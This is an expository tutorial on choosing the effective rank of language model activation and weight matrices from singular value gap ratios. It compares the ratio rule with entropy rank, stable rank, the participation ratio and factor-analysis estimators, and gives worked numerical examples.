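# Choosing the effective rank of language model representations from gaps between singular values

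## Singular values, gaps and the several meanings of rank

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. These numbers seldom vary independently, so a representation with thousands of coordinates may vary mostly along far fewer directions. Its effective rank is the number of directions that someone judges sufficient to describe it. People need this number when they compress a model, choose how many directions to keep for an analysis, or compare layers. A common way to choose it is to sort the directions from strongest to weakest and cut the list where the strength falls most sharply.

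### From activations to singular values

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It maps each token to a vector of d numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from them and adds it to them. A final step turns the last vector into scores, or logits, one for every token that could come next. The vectors in between are the hidden activations. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, d stays the same from layer to layer, which makes the layers easy to compare. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with eight billion parameters, d is 4,096. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) relies on this constant width to follow the activations of 28 models through all their layers.

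A single activation is one point in d-dimensional space, so it has no spread. To study many activations, researchers stack them as the rows of an n × d matrix A. The meaning of a row depends on the study. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, use one row per token, collect 10 million rows, and subtract the average row so that the matrix describes the spread around the average. Joshi and colleagues keep only the last token of each prompt, so each row represents a whole question. Logits, weights and weight updates also form matrices, and everything below applies to them too.

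The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a product, A = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are directions v1, v2, ... in activation space, each of length one and at right angles to the others. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values σ1 ≥ σ2 ≥ ... ≥ 0. Multiplying A by vk gives σk times uk, the matching column of U, which also has length one. The singular value σk is therefore the square root of the sum of the squared components of the n activations along vk. If the rows of A have mean zero, σk divided by √n is the standard deviation of the activations along vk, so v1 is the direction of greatest spread, and each later vk is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones.

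Rudelson and Vershynin (2008), in *Sampling from Large Matrices*, give the standard result that keeping the first k directions yields the best rank-k approximation to a matrix. The spectral norm of the error, which is the most it can stretch a unit vector, is then exactly σk+1. Choosing a rank therefore also means choosing how large an error to accept. A steep drop after σk makes k an attractive choice because adding one more direction would reduce the error only a little.

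### The gap ratio

Take a matrix with these eight singular values, an example that will serve throughout:

10, 8, 6, 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.02

The gap ratio at position k is σk/σk+1, one singular value divided by the next. Here the seven ratios are 1.25, 1.33, 6, 1.11, 1.13, 1.14 and 35. The ratio rule sets the rank to the k with the largest ratio. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) defines the rule this way for matrices whose rows are successive changes to a model's parameters. Some variants restrict the search or measure the drop differently.

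On the whole list the rule returns 7, since 0.7 is 35 times 0.02. Most people looking at it would probably say 3. The answers differ because "rank" can refer to either of two different questions, not because of an arithmetic error.

### What a rank may be counting

It may count how many directions the matrix can have at all. A matrix of 500 activations with 4,096 coordinates each has at most 500 nonzero singular values, whatever the model has learned. The architecture can impose a lower limit. A transformer's attention layer, which moves information between tokens, divides its work among several heads, and each head passes its result through a narrower space. Wang and colleagues note that the width of this space limits the rank of a head's output. If 32 heads share 4,096 coordinates equally, each head's output can have at most 128 directions. Its spectrum will show an enormous gap after position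 128, which is predictable without running the model. The 0.02 in the example may likewise be a little rounding error from a coarse number format, in a matrix with room for only seven directions.

A rank may also count the directions that rise above noise. A matrix of random numbers has singular values too, and in a finite sample they form a closely spaced group well away from zero, called the noise bulk. Kritchman and Nadler (2008), working on chemical measurements, describe the common task as distinguishing small eigenvalues that come from a signal from large ones that come from noise. Their method tests the eigenvalues one at a time to see whether noise alone could have produced a value that large. In the example, 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 look like a noise bulk, which would leave three directions that carry signal.

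But those four values could equally belong to weak directions that the model really uses, perhaps for distinctions that seldom come up in the sampled text. In that case, the drop from 6 to 1 separates strong directions from weak ones, and 3 is the number of dominant directions. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, gives an example of a fitted model that has rank 10 but holds 95% of its variance in two dominant dimensions.

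A gap may mark any of these boundaries, and we can't tell which from the eight numbers alone. The different questions can also have very different answers for the same real matrix. Xu compared the ratio rule with a test from random matrix theory, which computes how large singular values can get under pure noise, on updates to the 124-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. The test put seven directions above noise, while the ratio rule gave one or two, depending on the stage of training. Xu takes the smaller number to be the correct noise boundary and attributes the discrepancy to the test's assumption that noise is equally strong in every direction. That assumption does fail in his data, but its failure doesn't show that the ratio rule found the noise boundary. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026), which applies the same rule to training updates, places the largest ratio inside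 the signal, between directions that are already well separated from noise. On that reading, the rule counts only the dominant directions and leaves out weaker ones that also carry signal.

### Other measures on the same spectrum

Much of the literature does not use gaps to choose the effective rank. The table lists the usual alternatives and their values for the example, next to the ratio rule.

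| Measure | How to compute it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio rule, whole list | the k with the largest σk/σk+1 | 7 |
| Variance rank, 95% | the smallest k whose first k squared singular values make up 95% of the sum of all squares | 3 |
| Entropy rank | exp(−Σ pi ln pi), with pi = σi/Σσj | 4.5 |
| Stable rank | Σσi² / σ1² | 2.0 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσi²)² / Σσi⁴ | 2.7 |

The variance rank is the easiest to explain, but it depends explicitly on a threshold that the spectrum does not determine. The squares in the example add up to 202.94, and the first three account for 200 of that, or 98.6%. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) describes 80% as a common threshold in neuroscience. That threshold would give a rank of 2 here, while 99% would give 4.

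Roy and Vetterli introduced the entropy rank in *The Effective Rank* (2007) because they wanted to adjust parameters until a matrix lost rank. Ordinary rank is a whole number, so an optimiser cannot lower it gradually. Their measure scales the singular values to sum to one, treats them as probabilities and takes the exponential of their entropy. The result equals the ordinary rank when all the nonzero singular values are equal, and is lower otherwise. In one of their examples, a four-by-four matrix of correlated entries with the correlation parameter at 0.9 has a rank of 4 and an entropy rank of about 1.5.

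Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, which in the example is 202.94/100, or about 2.03. It lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) points out that stable rank changes continuously with the matrix, whereas the ordinary rank can jump when one entry changes slightly. Rudelson and Vershynin call stable rank "numerical rank", but here, as elsewhere, that term means the number of singular values above rounding error.

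The participation ratio is also computed from the squared singular values. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer version of rank. If m of the squares are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is m. If one of those m squares then shrinks to zero, the ratio falls gradually from m to m − 1, while the rank stays at m until that square reaches zero.

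The answers range from 2 to 7 because the measures describe different properties of the spectrum. The ratio rule cuts at the largest ratio between neighbouring values, so a single pair can decide the answer. Raising the last value in the example from 0.02 to 0.6 makes the 6 at position three the largest ratio, and the answer falls from 7 to 3. The same change raises the entropy rank only from 4.5 to 4.8, and the variance rank, stable rank and participation ratio keep the values in the table. Entropy rank, stable rank and participation ratio summarise how evenly the strength is spread over the whole list and do not mark a place to cut. An entropy rank of 4.5 does not imply a gap between the fourth and fifth singular values, and this spectrum has none there.

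These three summaries give different weight to the small values. For 10, 8 and 6 alone, the entropy rank would be 2.9 and the participation ratio 2.6. The five small values add about 1.5 to the entropy rank and less than 0.1 to the participation ratio, because they make up 12.5% of the sum of singular values but only 1.4% of the sum of squares. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) gives a second reason, which is that entropy is more sensitive to the tail even when both measures start from the same eigenvalues. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) adds that in this case the participation ratio can never exceed the entropy measure.

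*Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020), a tutorial for psychologists, groups all three measures into one family. Each converts an entropy of the normalised eigenvalues into the number of equal directions that would have the same entropy. They differ in a parameter that sets how heavily large eigenvalues count. For the squared singular values in the example, Shannon entropy gives 3.0. The quadratic version gives the participation ratio, 2.7, and the extreme version, which depends only on the largest eigenvalue, gives the stable rank, 2.0.

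The 3.0 differs from the table's entropy rank of 4.5 because the two calculations apply the same formula to different inputs. Roy and Vetterli's definition, applied to the activation matrix, uses the singular values, while Del Giudice starts from eigenvalues of a covariance or correlation matrix, which for mean-centred activations are proportional to the squared singular values. Researchers call both numbers "effective rank", so anyone comparing two published figures first has to check whether the singular values were squared.

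Del Giudice considers the version based on the largest eigenvalue too insensitive for most practical work. That criticism is fair if the aim is to describe a whole dataset, but Rudelson and Vershynin had a different aim. They wanted a quantity that stays stable under small disturbances. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026), a study of how neural network activations change over time, reports both stable rank, to detect a single dominant direction, and entropy rank, to capture strength spread over many directions. Reporting both seems sensible, but neither can replace a cutoff.

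### Flat subspaces and curved surfaces

Every measure so far counts straight directions, but data on a curved surface can sometimes be described with fewer coordinates. The intrinsic dimension is the least number of coordinates needed to describe the data when those coordinates may follow a curved surface. For example, seven points spaced evenly around a circle of radius one, centered at the origin of a 4,096-dimensional space, form a matrix with two nonzero singular values, both about 1.87. The gap after the second is infinite, and stable rank, entropy rank and participation ratio all equal 2. The intrinsic dimension of the circle is 1, because the angle alone is enough to locate any point on it.

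Bending the circle out of its plane makes it occupy more linear directions, but its intrinsic dimension stays at 1. Jazayeri and Ostojic discuss an example from recordings of cells in the mouse brain that track which way the animal is facing. The activity forms a ring, but the ring is twisted like an elastic band and takes up many more linear directions. The entropy measure can also be lower than the intrinsic dimension. Del Giudice gives the example of a solid, elongated ellipsoid, where describing a point inside takes three coordinates but the entropy measure can be as low as 1.5.

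Language models have circles of this kind, or something close to them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that activations for the days of the week form a ring in a plane, in both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) accepts the circular arrangement but finds little evidence that the arcs between the days mean anything to the model, and describes the days as seven separate spokes. The disagreement affects the intrinsic dimension, because a continuous angle is meaningful only if the positions between the days are. It doesn't affect the number of linear directions, which is two in either case.

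Estimating an intrinsic dimension requires different tools from the singular value decomposition. A popular one, TwoNN, divides the distance from each point to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. It then estimates the dimension from the distribution of these ratios, which exceed 2 for about half the points on a line but only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. Joshi and colleagues applied TwoNN and two related estimators to their 28 models and found that the estimated dimension typically rises through the early layers, peaks and then falls.

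Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that the true intrinsic dimension can only stay the same or fall from layer to layer. Nearly every component of a neural network can stretch distances by at most some fixed factor, and a map with that property can flatten a surface into a curve but cannot turn a curve into a surface. The estimates nonetheless rise in vision models and in three language models that they tested, including Llama-3.1-8B. Perhaps the layers enlarge variation that was initially too small to affect which points are neighbours. These estimates are therefore a poor check on a rank cutoff. Even an exact value would not determine the cutoff, since data with an intrinsic dimension of 1 can have a linear rank of 2 or 200.

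## Choosing and preparing the matrix

The spectrum depends on which matrix one decomposes and how one prepares it. Either choice can move a gap in the spectrum, and some choices create a gap unrelated to what the model learned.

### Candidate matrices

Work on language models uses six main kinds of matrix. In the table, n is the number of sampled activations, d the model's width, m the number of prompt pairs, p the number of parameters and w the number of updates. The last column gives the rank ceiling, the highest rank the matrix can have.

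| Matrix | Size | Question | Rank ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at one layer | n × d | Along how many directions do the model's states vary on this text? | smaller of n and d |
| Differences between paired prompts | m × d | Along how many directions do two kinds of prompt differ? | smaller of m and d |
| Logits | n × vocabulary | In how many independent ways do the predictions vary? | smaller of n and d |
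| One weight matrix | inputs × outputs | How many directions can this step pass on? | its shorter side |
| A head's value-output product | d × d | How many directions can this head copy between tokens? | width of the head |
| Parameter updates | w × p | Along how many directions is training moving the model? | w |

A transformer layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Each adds its own contribution to the residual stream, a running vector that is the sum of everything so far. The activations at one layer can therefore be taken from the attention output, the MLP output or the residual stream. Wang and colleagues decompose all three.

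Differences between the activations for paired prompts suit a narrower question, because subtraction removes whatever the two prompts share. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) wrote 50 pairs of prompts for each of five traits, such as formality. They averaged the differences to get a steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They also computed the direction of greatest variance in the activations for the same pairs. The absolute cosine between the two directions, which would be 1 if they lay on the same line, ranged from 0.08 to 0.54. Decomposing the raw activations is therefore a poor substitute for decomposing the differences.

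A matrix of logits has many more columns than a matrix of activations, but its maximum rank is no higher. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, write logits as the final hidden activations multiplied by a d × vocabulary matrix, where d is the activation width. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 4,096, at least 45,904 singular values must be zero. The multiplication also stretches some directions more than others, so logits and final activations can have gaps in different places. Adding the same number to every logit in a row leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so it makes sense to subtract each row's mean before computing the singular values. Otherwise, the largest singular value may belong to a direction that has no effect on the predictions.

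The spectrum of a weight matrix can be computed without a sample of text. It shows how strongly a step would stretch each possible input, but not which inputs the model produces. Wang and colleagues separate these two factors for attention outputs. The variance of the output along a direction equals the squared stretch from the output weights times the variance of the heads' combined result along the matching direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads' result shapes the top of the spectrum, and the weights cause most of the decline in the tail. A gap in the spectrum of the weights may therefore not appear in the activations. A low effective rank in the weights also does not necessarily mean that the loss is getting worse. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) tracked the effective rank of weights in two models with 14 million parameters. A sharp drop coincided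 with worsening loss in one model, but the other reached a low rank in one run without its loss getting worse.

When two weight matrices only act together, their product is the better matrix to decompose. An attention head multiplies its input by a value matrix WV, of size d × 128 in a typical model, and later multiplies the result by an output matrix WO, of size 128 × d. For any invertible 128 × 128 matrix M, replacing the pair with WV·M and M⁻¹·WO leaves the head's function unchanged but can change the spectra of the two separate matrices almost arbitrarily. The product WV·WO and its spectrum stay the same.

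Parameter updates describe how a model changes during training, unlike its weights at a single moment. Xu measures each update between copies of the model saved 200 steps apart, then stacks ten updates as the rows of a matrix. The matrix has more than a hundred million columns, but with only ten rows it has at most ten nonzero singular values.

### How many samples, and which tokens

The rank of an activation matrix can't exceed the number of samples. Venkatesh and Kurapath collected activations for 200 prompts from a version of Llama-3.1-8B. They found between 57 and 63 singular values of the covariance matrix above 0.01 and described the remaining directions as having no measurable effect on the output. But with only 200 rows, at least 3,896 of the 4,096 directions, or 95%, have no variance. The paper reports that about 94% of directions are unused, which is below that minimum. Its percentages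 match a calculation that uses 1,000 instead of the width of 4,096, while the paper's formula gives about 98.5%. The sharp drop in the spectrum can't support the paper's main claim, though the paper also tests that claim separately with behavioural experiments.

The matrix needs many more rows than dimensions. If the entries of a matrix with n rows and d dimensions are independent random numbers with variance one, its singular values run from about √n − √d to √n + √d. When n equals d, the lower end is close to zero and the last few gap ratios can be very large, even though every direction has the same true variance. The largest singular value is still about three times the smallest at n = 4d, and about 1.2 times the smallest at n = 100d. Wang and colleagues checked their sample size by repeating one decomposition on five different sets of 10 million tokens. No singular value had a standard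 deviation above 0.5% of its mean, and the entropy rank was 2,523 with a standard deviation of 0.4. They also point out that tokens from the same document tend to have similar activations, so the number of rows overstates the amount of independent data. For the same total number of tokens, taking a few from each of many documents gives more independent data than taking many from a few long ones.

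Li and colleagues use only the last token of each of 15,000 sequences, because that token's final-layer vector determines the next prediction and can contain information from the whole context. They found that rank rose and fell over training, and this pattern kept its shape when they varied the number and length of the sequences. This supports the trend, but it doesn't show that a gap between singular values would stay in the same position.

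The choice of text can matter more than any of this. Wang and colleagues measured the entropy rank of the residual stream in the middle of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and found 3,140 on a broad Chinese dataset and 2,000 on computer code. The attention output's rank differed little, at 2,356 on the Chinese dataset and 2,410 on the code. The residual stream's rank therefore depends on the dataset as well as the model, so a rank from one narrow dataset should not be reported as a property of the model alone.

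### Subtracting the mean and rescaling

If μ is the average row of A and B is the matrix after subtracting it, then AᵀA = BᵀB + nμμᵀ. Leaving the mean in adds a single direction, whose strength grows with the square root of the number of rows. Suppose the eight-value example from the previous section came from 10,000 centred rows, and the original rows had a mean of length 1 at right angles to all eight directions. The uncentred list is then

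100, 10, 8, 6, 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.02

and the first gap ratio is 10. Setting aside the rounding error at the end, the ratio rule now gives 1 where it used to give 3. More rows would make the false gap larger.

Subtracting the mean is the right default for activations, but not for every matrix. When the rows are differences between paired prompts, their mean is the steering vector, so centring removes the direction that most people are looking for. Xu keeps the mean of his updates for a similar reason, since one of the two dominant directions in his smaller model is a steady drift. The choice of rows to average also matters. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) subtracts the average over the tokens of one prompt, and a matrix prepared this way cannot show how prompts differ.

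Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant does not change the gap ratios, but it can change a count such as "singular values above 0.01". Rescaling each coordinate separately can change the ratios as well. If the eight directions in the example are coordinate axes, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation makes all eight singular values equal. This removes the gaps and gives the coordinate that held only rounding error as much weight as the strongest one.

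The network's behaviour doesn't determine which scale is correct. Venkatesh and Kurapath show that one can multiply a layer's activations by any invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse without changing the input the next layer receives. Their proof covers a simple layered network. Transformers allow less freedom, because many layers read the same residual stream and normalisation steps come in between. But a normalisation step usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, which can equally be treated as part of the next weight matrix. Activations recorded before and after that factor have different spectra, and neither is more correct. The model's own scale at a stated point is a reasonable choice, and a gap is more credible if it remains after standardising the coordinates.

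### Tokens with very large activations

In many models, the hidden vector of a prompt's first token grows to a very large norm. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, report that this norm increases by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in six models. They prove that one such row of the representation matrix is enough to produce a dominant singular value.

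Let M be the squared length of the long row and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest singular value is the most that the matrix can stretch a unit vector, so the unit vector along the long row gives σ1² ≥ M + αR, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other rows line up with the long one. All the squared singular values add up to M + R, so those after the first add up to at most (1 − α)R. Therefore σ1²/σ2² is at least M/R. If the first token's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 1,000 others, M/R is 1,000 and the first gap ratio is at least 31.6, whatever the rest of the prompt contains.

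An intervention on Llama 3 8B supports this account. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first layer's MLP contribution to the first token only, the entropy of the squared singular values stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to its usual 0.02. The paper labels this quantity both as bits and as normalised entropy, so it is hard to convert into a number of directions. The first token's long vector appears at the same layer whatever the prompt, and the ratio of its length to that of the other tokens' vectors falls from more than 1,000 to less than 10 in the last layers. Comparing the ranks of different layers with this token included may therefore mostly measure the length of its vector.

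Centring barely helps, because subtracting the average in a prompt of T tokens removes only about 1/T of the long row's squared length. Dropping the token works better. Wang and colleagues exclude special tokens, including the one that marks the start of a text, when they collect activations to train autoencoders. In their spectral analysis, they discard any activation whose length is more than five standard deviations from the average. This second filter works when long vectors are rare, but it can't remove anything from a prompt of 26 tokens or fewer, because no value in such a small sample can be that far from the average. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues note that several tokens may have long vectors. If these vectors point in different directions, the largest gap can fall after the second or third singular value, where it is easier to mistake for a meaningful result.

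The model does use these vectors. They occur with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of the attention from many heads despite having little meaning. In Llama 3 8B, the sinks vanished along with the long vector. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) treats a sink as a single strong direction added to a noise bulk. But *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that after one layer the first token's vector points in almost the same direction for every input, so the gap it causes carries almost no information about the text. Whether to drop the token depends on the purpose. A study of sinks should keep it, and *Before Attention Sinks Form* found that the spectrum helps predict when a sink will appear.

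### Precision and very wide matrices

Models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with between two and three significant digits. Between 512 and 1,024 it can represent only multiples of 4, so if a coordinate is near 1,000, variations much smaller than 4 are lost. Converting to a finer format or subtracting the mean afterwards does not recover them. Wang and colleagues count only singular values above 1% of the largest, a threshold they tie to the resolution of bfloat16. This is probably stricter than necessary, since the rounding errors of different entries partly cancel along any one direction. Running the model again in 32-bit arithmetic is a more direct check, because a gap that comes from rounding will move or disappear.

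When a matrix X has few rows and very many columns, one can find its singular values without decomposing X itself. Xu computes G = XXᵀ, the small matrix of dot products between rows. If Gu = λu with λ above zero, multiplying both sides by Xᵀ gives (XᵀX)(Xᵀu) = λ(Xᵀu). Every nonzero eigenvalue of G is therefore also an eigenvalue of the much larger matrix XᵀX, and its square root is a singular value of X. For ten updates to GPT-2, 55 dot products are enough. For a matrix A with many more rows than columns, one can use AᵀA instead. If A holds ten million activations of width 4,096, it takes up 164 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, while AᵀA takes up 67 megabytes and can be summed batch by batch.

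Using eigenvalues as a shortcut causes two problems. First, the ratio of two eigenvalues is the square of the ratio of the corresponding singular values, so a gap of 6 becomes 36. The largest ratio stays in the same position, but its size can't be compared with singular value ratios. The notation can hide this difference, because some papers, including Li and colleagues', write σ for eigenvalues. Second, squaring loses precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, singular values below roughly 1/3,000 of the largest are lost to rounding error, while in 64-bit arithmetic the limit is about one part in a hundred million.

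Exact dot products still require the full updates. To avoid storing them, Xu replaces each update with its dot products with a set of random vectors, which a program can regenerate from a seed. Xu tested this on windows of ten updates to a 51-million-parameter model. With 100 random vectors, the gap ratio σ2/σ3 was off by 7.4% on average and 20.2% at worst. With 1,000 vectors, it was off by 2.5% on average and 6.4% at worst.

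Xu concludes that 100 vectors are enough for a window of ten. That seems fair for the smaller model, where the ratio averages 1.36 and peaks at 1.79. In GPT-2, the ratio averages only about 1.08, and the mean error with 100 vectors is 5.7%. The typical error is about three-quarters of the ratio's distance from 1, which is easily enough to change which ratio is largest. The error is still 3.1% with 500 vectors, so exact dot products are safer for gaps this small.

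### What to record

Another person needs the following to reproduce a spectrum:

- the model and checkpoint, the layer, and the exact point within the layer, including whether it comes before or after normalisation
- the dataset, the number of rows and documents, the maximum length of a text, and the rule for choosing tokens
- which mean was subtracted, if any, and any rescaling of coordinates
- the rule for dropping tokens or coordinates, and how many it removed
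- the number format of the model, of the stored matrix and of the decomposition
- the number of random vectors and the seed, if there was a projection
- the full list of singular values, marked as singular values or as eigenvalues

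## Computing the cutoff from the ratios

Once the matrix is ready, the ratio rule takes only a few lines of code. The main remaining decision is the largest rank the rule may return. This limit is needed because ratios near the end of a spectrum can be enormous for reasons unrelated to what the model learned.

### The procedure

1. Sort the singular values from largest to smallest and set aside any zeros, since dividing by zero gives an infinite ratio that always wins.
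2. Before looking at the ratios, choose kmax, the largest rank to consider.
3. Compute the gap ratio σk/σk+1 for every k from 1 to kmax.
4. Take the k with the largest ratio as the rank.
5. Report kmax and the full list of ratios together with the rank.

The table applies this to the example spectrum. The last two columns hold differences, which some other rules use.

| k | σk | σk/σk+1 | σk − σk+1 | σk² − σk+1² |
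|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.25 | 2 | 36 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.33 | 2 | 28 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.00 | 5 | 35 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.13 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.14 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 35 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.02 | | | |

With no limit the rule returns 7, and with kmax = 6 it returns 3. Choosing 6 because it gives the expected answer would be circular, so the limit needs a reason that doesn't depend on the ratios. Here the last value can be excluded because it is 0.2% of the largest, below the 1% threshold that Wang and colleagues link to the resolution of bfloat16. That leaves seven values and therefore six ratios, so kmax = 6.

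The rank ceiling also limits kmax, which should be at most 127 for an attention head with at most 128 directions. When the number of rows is close to the number of dimensions, kmax should be well below both, because even random numbers then produce large ratios at the end of the list. Economists often use much smaller limits. *Robust high dimensional factor models with applications to statistical machine learning* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a review of statistical methods for finding hidden common causes, gives 8 and 15 as typical choices. Those limits are reasonable if one expects a handful of causes, but for activations with an entropy rank of about 2,500, a limit of 15 would largely determine the estimated rank.

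It helps to report how the computed rank changes with the limit, kmax. In the example, the rank is 3 for every kmax from 3 to 6, but it is 2 when kmax is 2 and 7 when kmax is 7. If the rank keeps rising with kmax, the limit is determining the rank.

The full list of ratios is needed because the position of the largest ratio doesn't show how far it exceeds the others. In the example, the largest ratio is 6 and the next largest within the limit is 1.33. Another spectrum might have 1.36 and 1.35, and the rule would still return a single number. A classical result in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (Feng, 2026) gives a rough error bar. For n independent Gaussian rows with few dimensions, the standard error of each sample eigenvalue is about √(2/n) times the eigenvalue. The ratio of two singular values therefore has a relative standard error of about 1/√n,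 or 1% for 10,000 rows. This is small enough to distinguish 6 from 1.33, but not 1.36 from 1.35. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the real error is larger.

### Ratios and differences

The ratio rule chooses the same rank from singular values as from eigenvalues, because squaring keeps the gap ratios in the same order. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into the difference ln σk − ln σk+1, so the rule finds the largest drop in a plot of the singular values with a logarithmic vertical axis.

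A rule that takes the largest ordinary difference lacks this property. In the example it returns 3 for the singular values, where the largest difference is 5, and 1 for the eigenvalues, where the first three differences are 36, 28 and 35. The reason is that

σk² − σk+1² = (σk − σk+1)(σk + σk+1).

Squaring the singular values multiplies each difference by the sum of the two values, so differences near the top of the list grow more. The first difference becomes 2 × 18 = 36 and the third becomes 5 × 7 = 35. Because neither list is obviously the correct one, anyone who uses a difference rule has to state whether they applied it to the singular values or to their squares.

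Differences do have one advantage. Suppose independent noise adds the same variance in every direction, raising each eigenvalue in the example by 1. The list of eigenvalues becomes

101, 65, 37, 2, 1.81, 1.64, 1.49, 1.0004

The differences stay the same, but the eigenvalue ratio falls from 36 to 18.5 at position 3 and from 1,225 to 1.49 at position 7. The ratio rule now returns 3 without any limit. The last ratio was so large only because the final eigenvalue was close to zero. Ratios are therefore least reliable among the smallest eigenvalues, while differences are least reliable among the largest.

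### The statistical origin of the rule

The rule comes from factor analysis, a branch of statistics that explains many measured variables by a few hidden ones, called factors. An analyst has to decide how many factors there are before estimating them. In 1966 the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed the scree plot, named after the loose rock at the foot of a cliff, which shows the eigenvalues in order. The analyst looks for the point where the steep slope becomes nearly level. Later methods replaced this judgement by eye with a formula.

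Onatski (2009), in *Testing Hypotheses About the Number of Factors in Large Factor Models*, tests whether data have k0 factors or some larger number up to k1. With λk for the eigenvalues, the test statistic is the largest value of

(λk − λk+1) / (λk+1 − λk+2)

over the positions k after k0, up to k1. If there are only k0 factors, every eigenvalue in this range is noise and both differences should be small. Another factor makes a numerator large. The critical values come from the Tracy–Widom distribution, which describes how the largest eigenvalues of pure noise fluctuate. Onatski designed the test for time series and takes the eigenvalues from an estimate of how the variables move together at one chosen frequency.

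The position of the maximum can also be used to estimate the number of factors, as Fan, Guo and Zheng (2019) explain in *Estimating Number of Factors by Adjusted Eigenvalues Thresholding*. In the example the estimate is 3, where the statistic is 35/0.19, or 184. But a small denominator can make this estimate unstable. If the sixth singular value rises from 0.8 to 0.8995, almost level with the fifth, the statistic at position 4 rises to about 211 and the estimate changes to 4, even though the singular values on either side of the large drop are the same as before.

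Onatski's 2010 estimator returns the largest k, up to kmax, for which the difference λk − λk+1 is at least a threshold δ. It avoids the mistake of the simple difference rule because it takes the last sufficiently large drop instead of the largest one. In the example with kmax = 6, any δ above 0.19 and up to 35 gives k = 3. The appropriate δ depends on the scale of the data, and Onatski provides a way to estimate it from the spectrum.

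The information criterion that Bai and Ng published in 2002 uses the size of the eigenvalues. It adds a penalty for each factor to the average squared error that remains. In the version that Fan, Wang and colleagues give, a direction is worth keeping if its sample variance exceeds

d · s² · g, where g = ((n + d)/(nd)) · ln(nd/(n + d)).

Here s² is an estimate of the average noise variance. With 4,096 dimensions and ten times as many rows, d · g is about 9, so a direction must have about nine times the average noise variance to pass the cutoff. The ratio rule is attractive partly because it needs neither δ nor s².

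Lam and Yao published a ratio estimator for time series in 2012. Li, Wang and Yao (2014), in *Identifying the number of factors from singular values*, describe it as choosing the k with the smallest λk+1/λk, or equivalently the largest λk/λk+1. The eigenvalues come from a matrix of covariances between each observation and the next. Lam and Yao assume that noise is uncorrelated from one moment to the next, so in the population the noise contributes nothing to this matrix, and with K factors exactly K eigenvalues are above zero.

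In 2013 Ahn and Horenstein proposed two estimators for ordinary covariance matrices. Their eigenvalue ratio is λk/λk+1, which makes it the ratio rule on squared singular values. Their growth ratio uses Vk, the sum of all the eigenvalues after position k:

GR(k) = ln(Vk−1/Vk) / ln(Vk/Vk+1)

Since Vk−1/Vk equals 1 + λk/Vk, the numerator measures how large direction k is compared with everything after it. The denominator does the same for direction k + 1. In the example, V2 is 38.94, V3 is 2.94 and V4 is 1.94, so GR(3) = ln(13.24)/ln(1.515), or about 6.2. The growth ratios for positions 1 to 6 are 0.70, 0.38, 6.2, 0.77, 0.65 and 0.12.

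The growth ratio therefore gives 3, even without a limit, because the ratio at the last drop would need another singular value after the final one to form its denominator. Adding a ninth singular value of 0.015 makes the growth ratio at position 7 about 6.5 and changes the answer to 7, so the growth ratio also needs a sensible kmax.

| Rule | What it returns | Result for the example, kmax = 6 |
|---|---|---|
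| Onatski, 2009 | k with the largest (λk − λk+1)/(λk+1 − λk+2) | 3, at 184 |
| Onatski, 2010 | last k with λk − λk+1 ≥ δ | 3, for δ above 0.19 and up to 35 |
| Eigenvalue ratio | k with the largest λk/λk+1 | 3, at 36 |
| Growth ratio | k with the largest GR(k) | 3, at 6.2 |

The plain ratio rule always returns at least 1, even for pure noise. To allow for zero factors, Ahn and Horenstein place a mock eigenvalue at the front of the list, equal to the sum of all the eigenvalues divided by ln m, where m is the smaller of the numbers of rows and columns. The ratio at position zero is the mock eigenvalue divided by λ1. In the example this is 97.6/100, or 0.98, which is below the largest ratio, so the rule does not choose zero.

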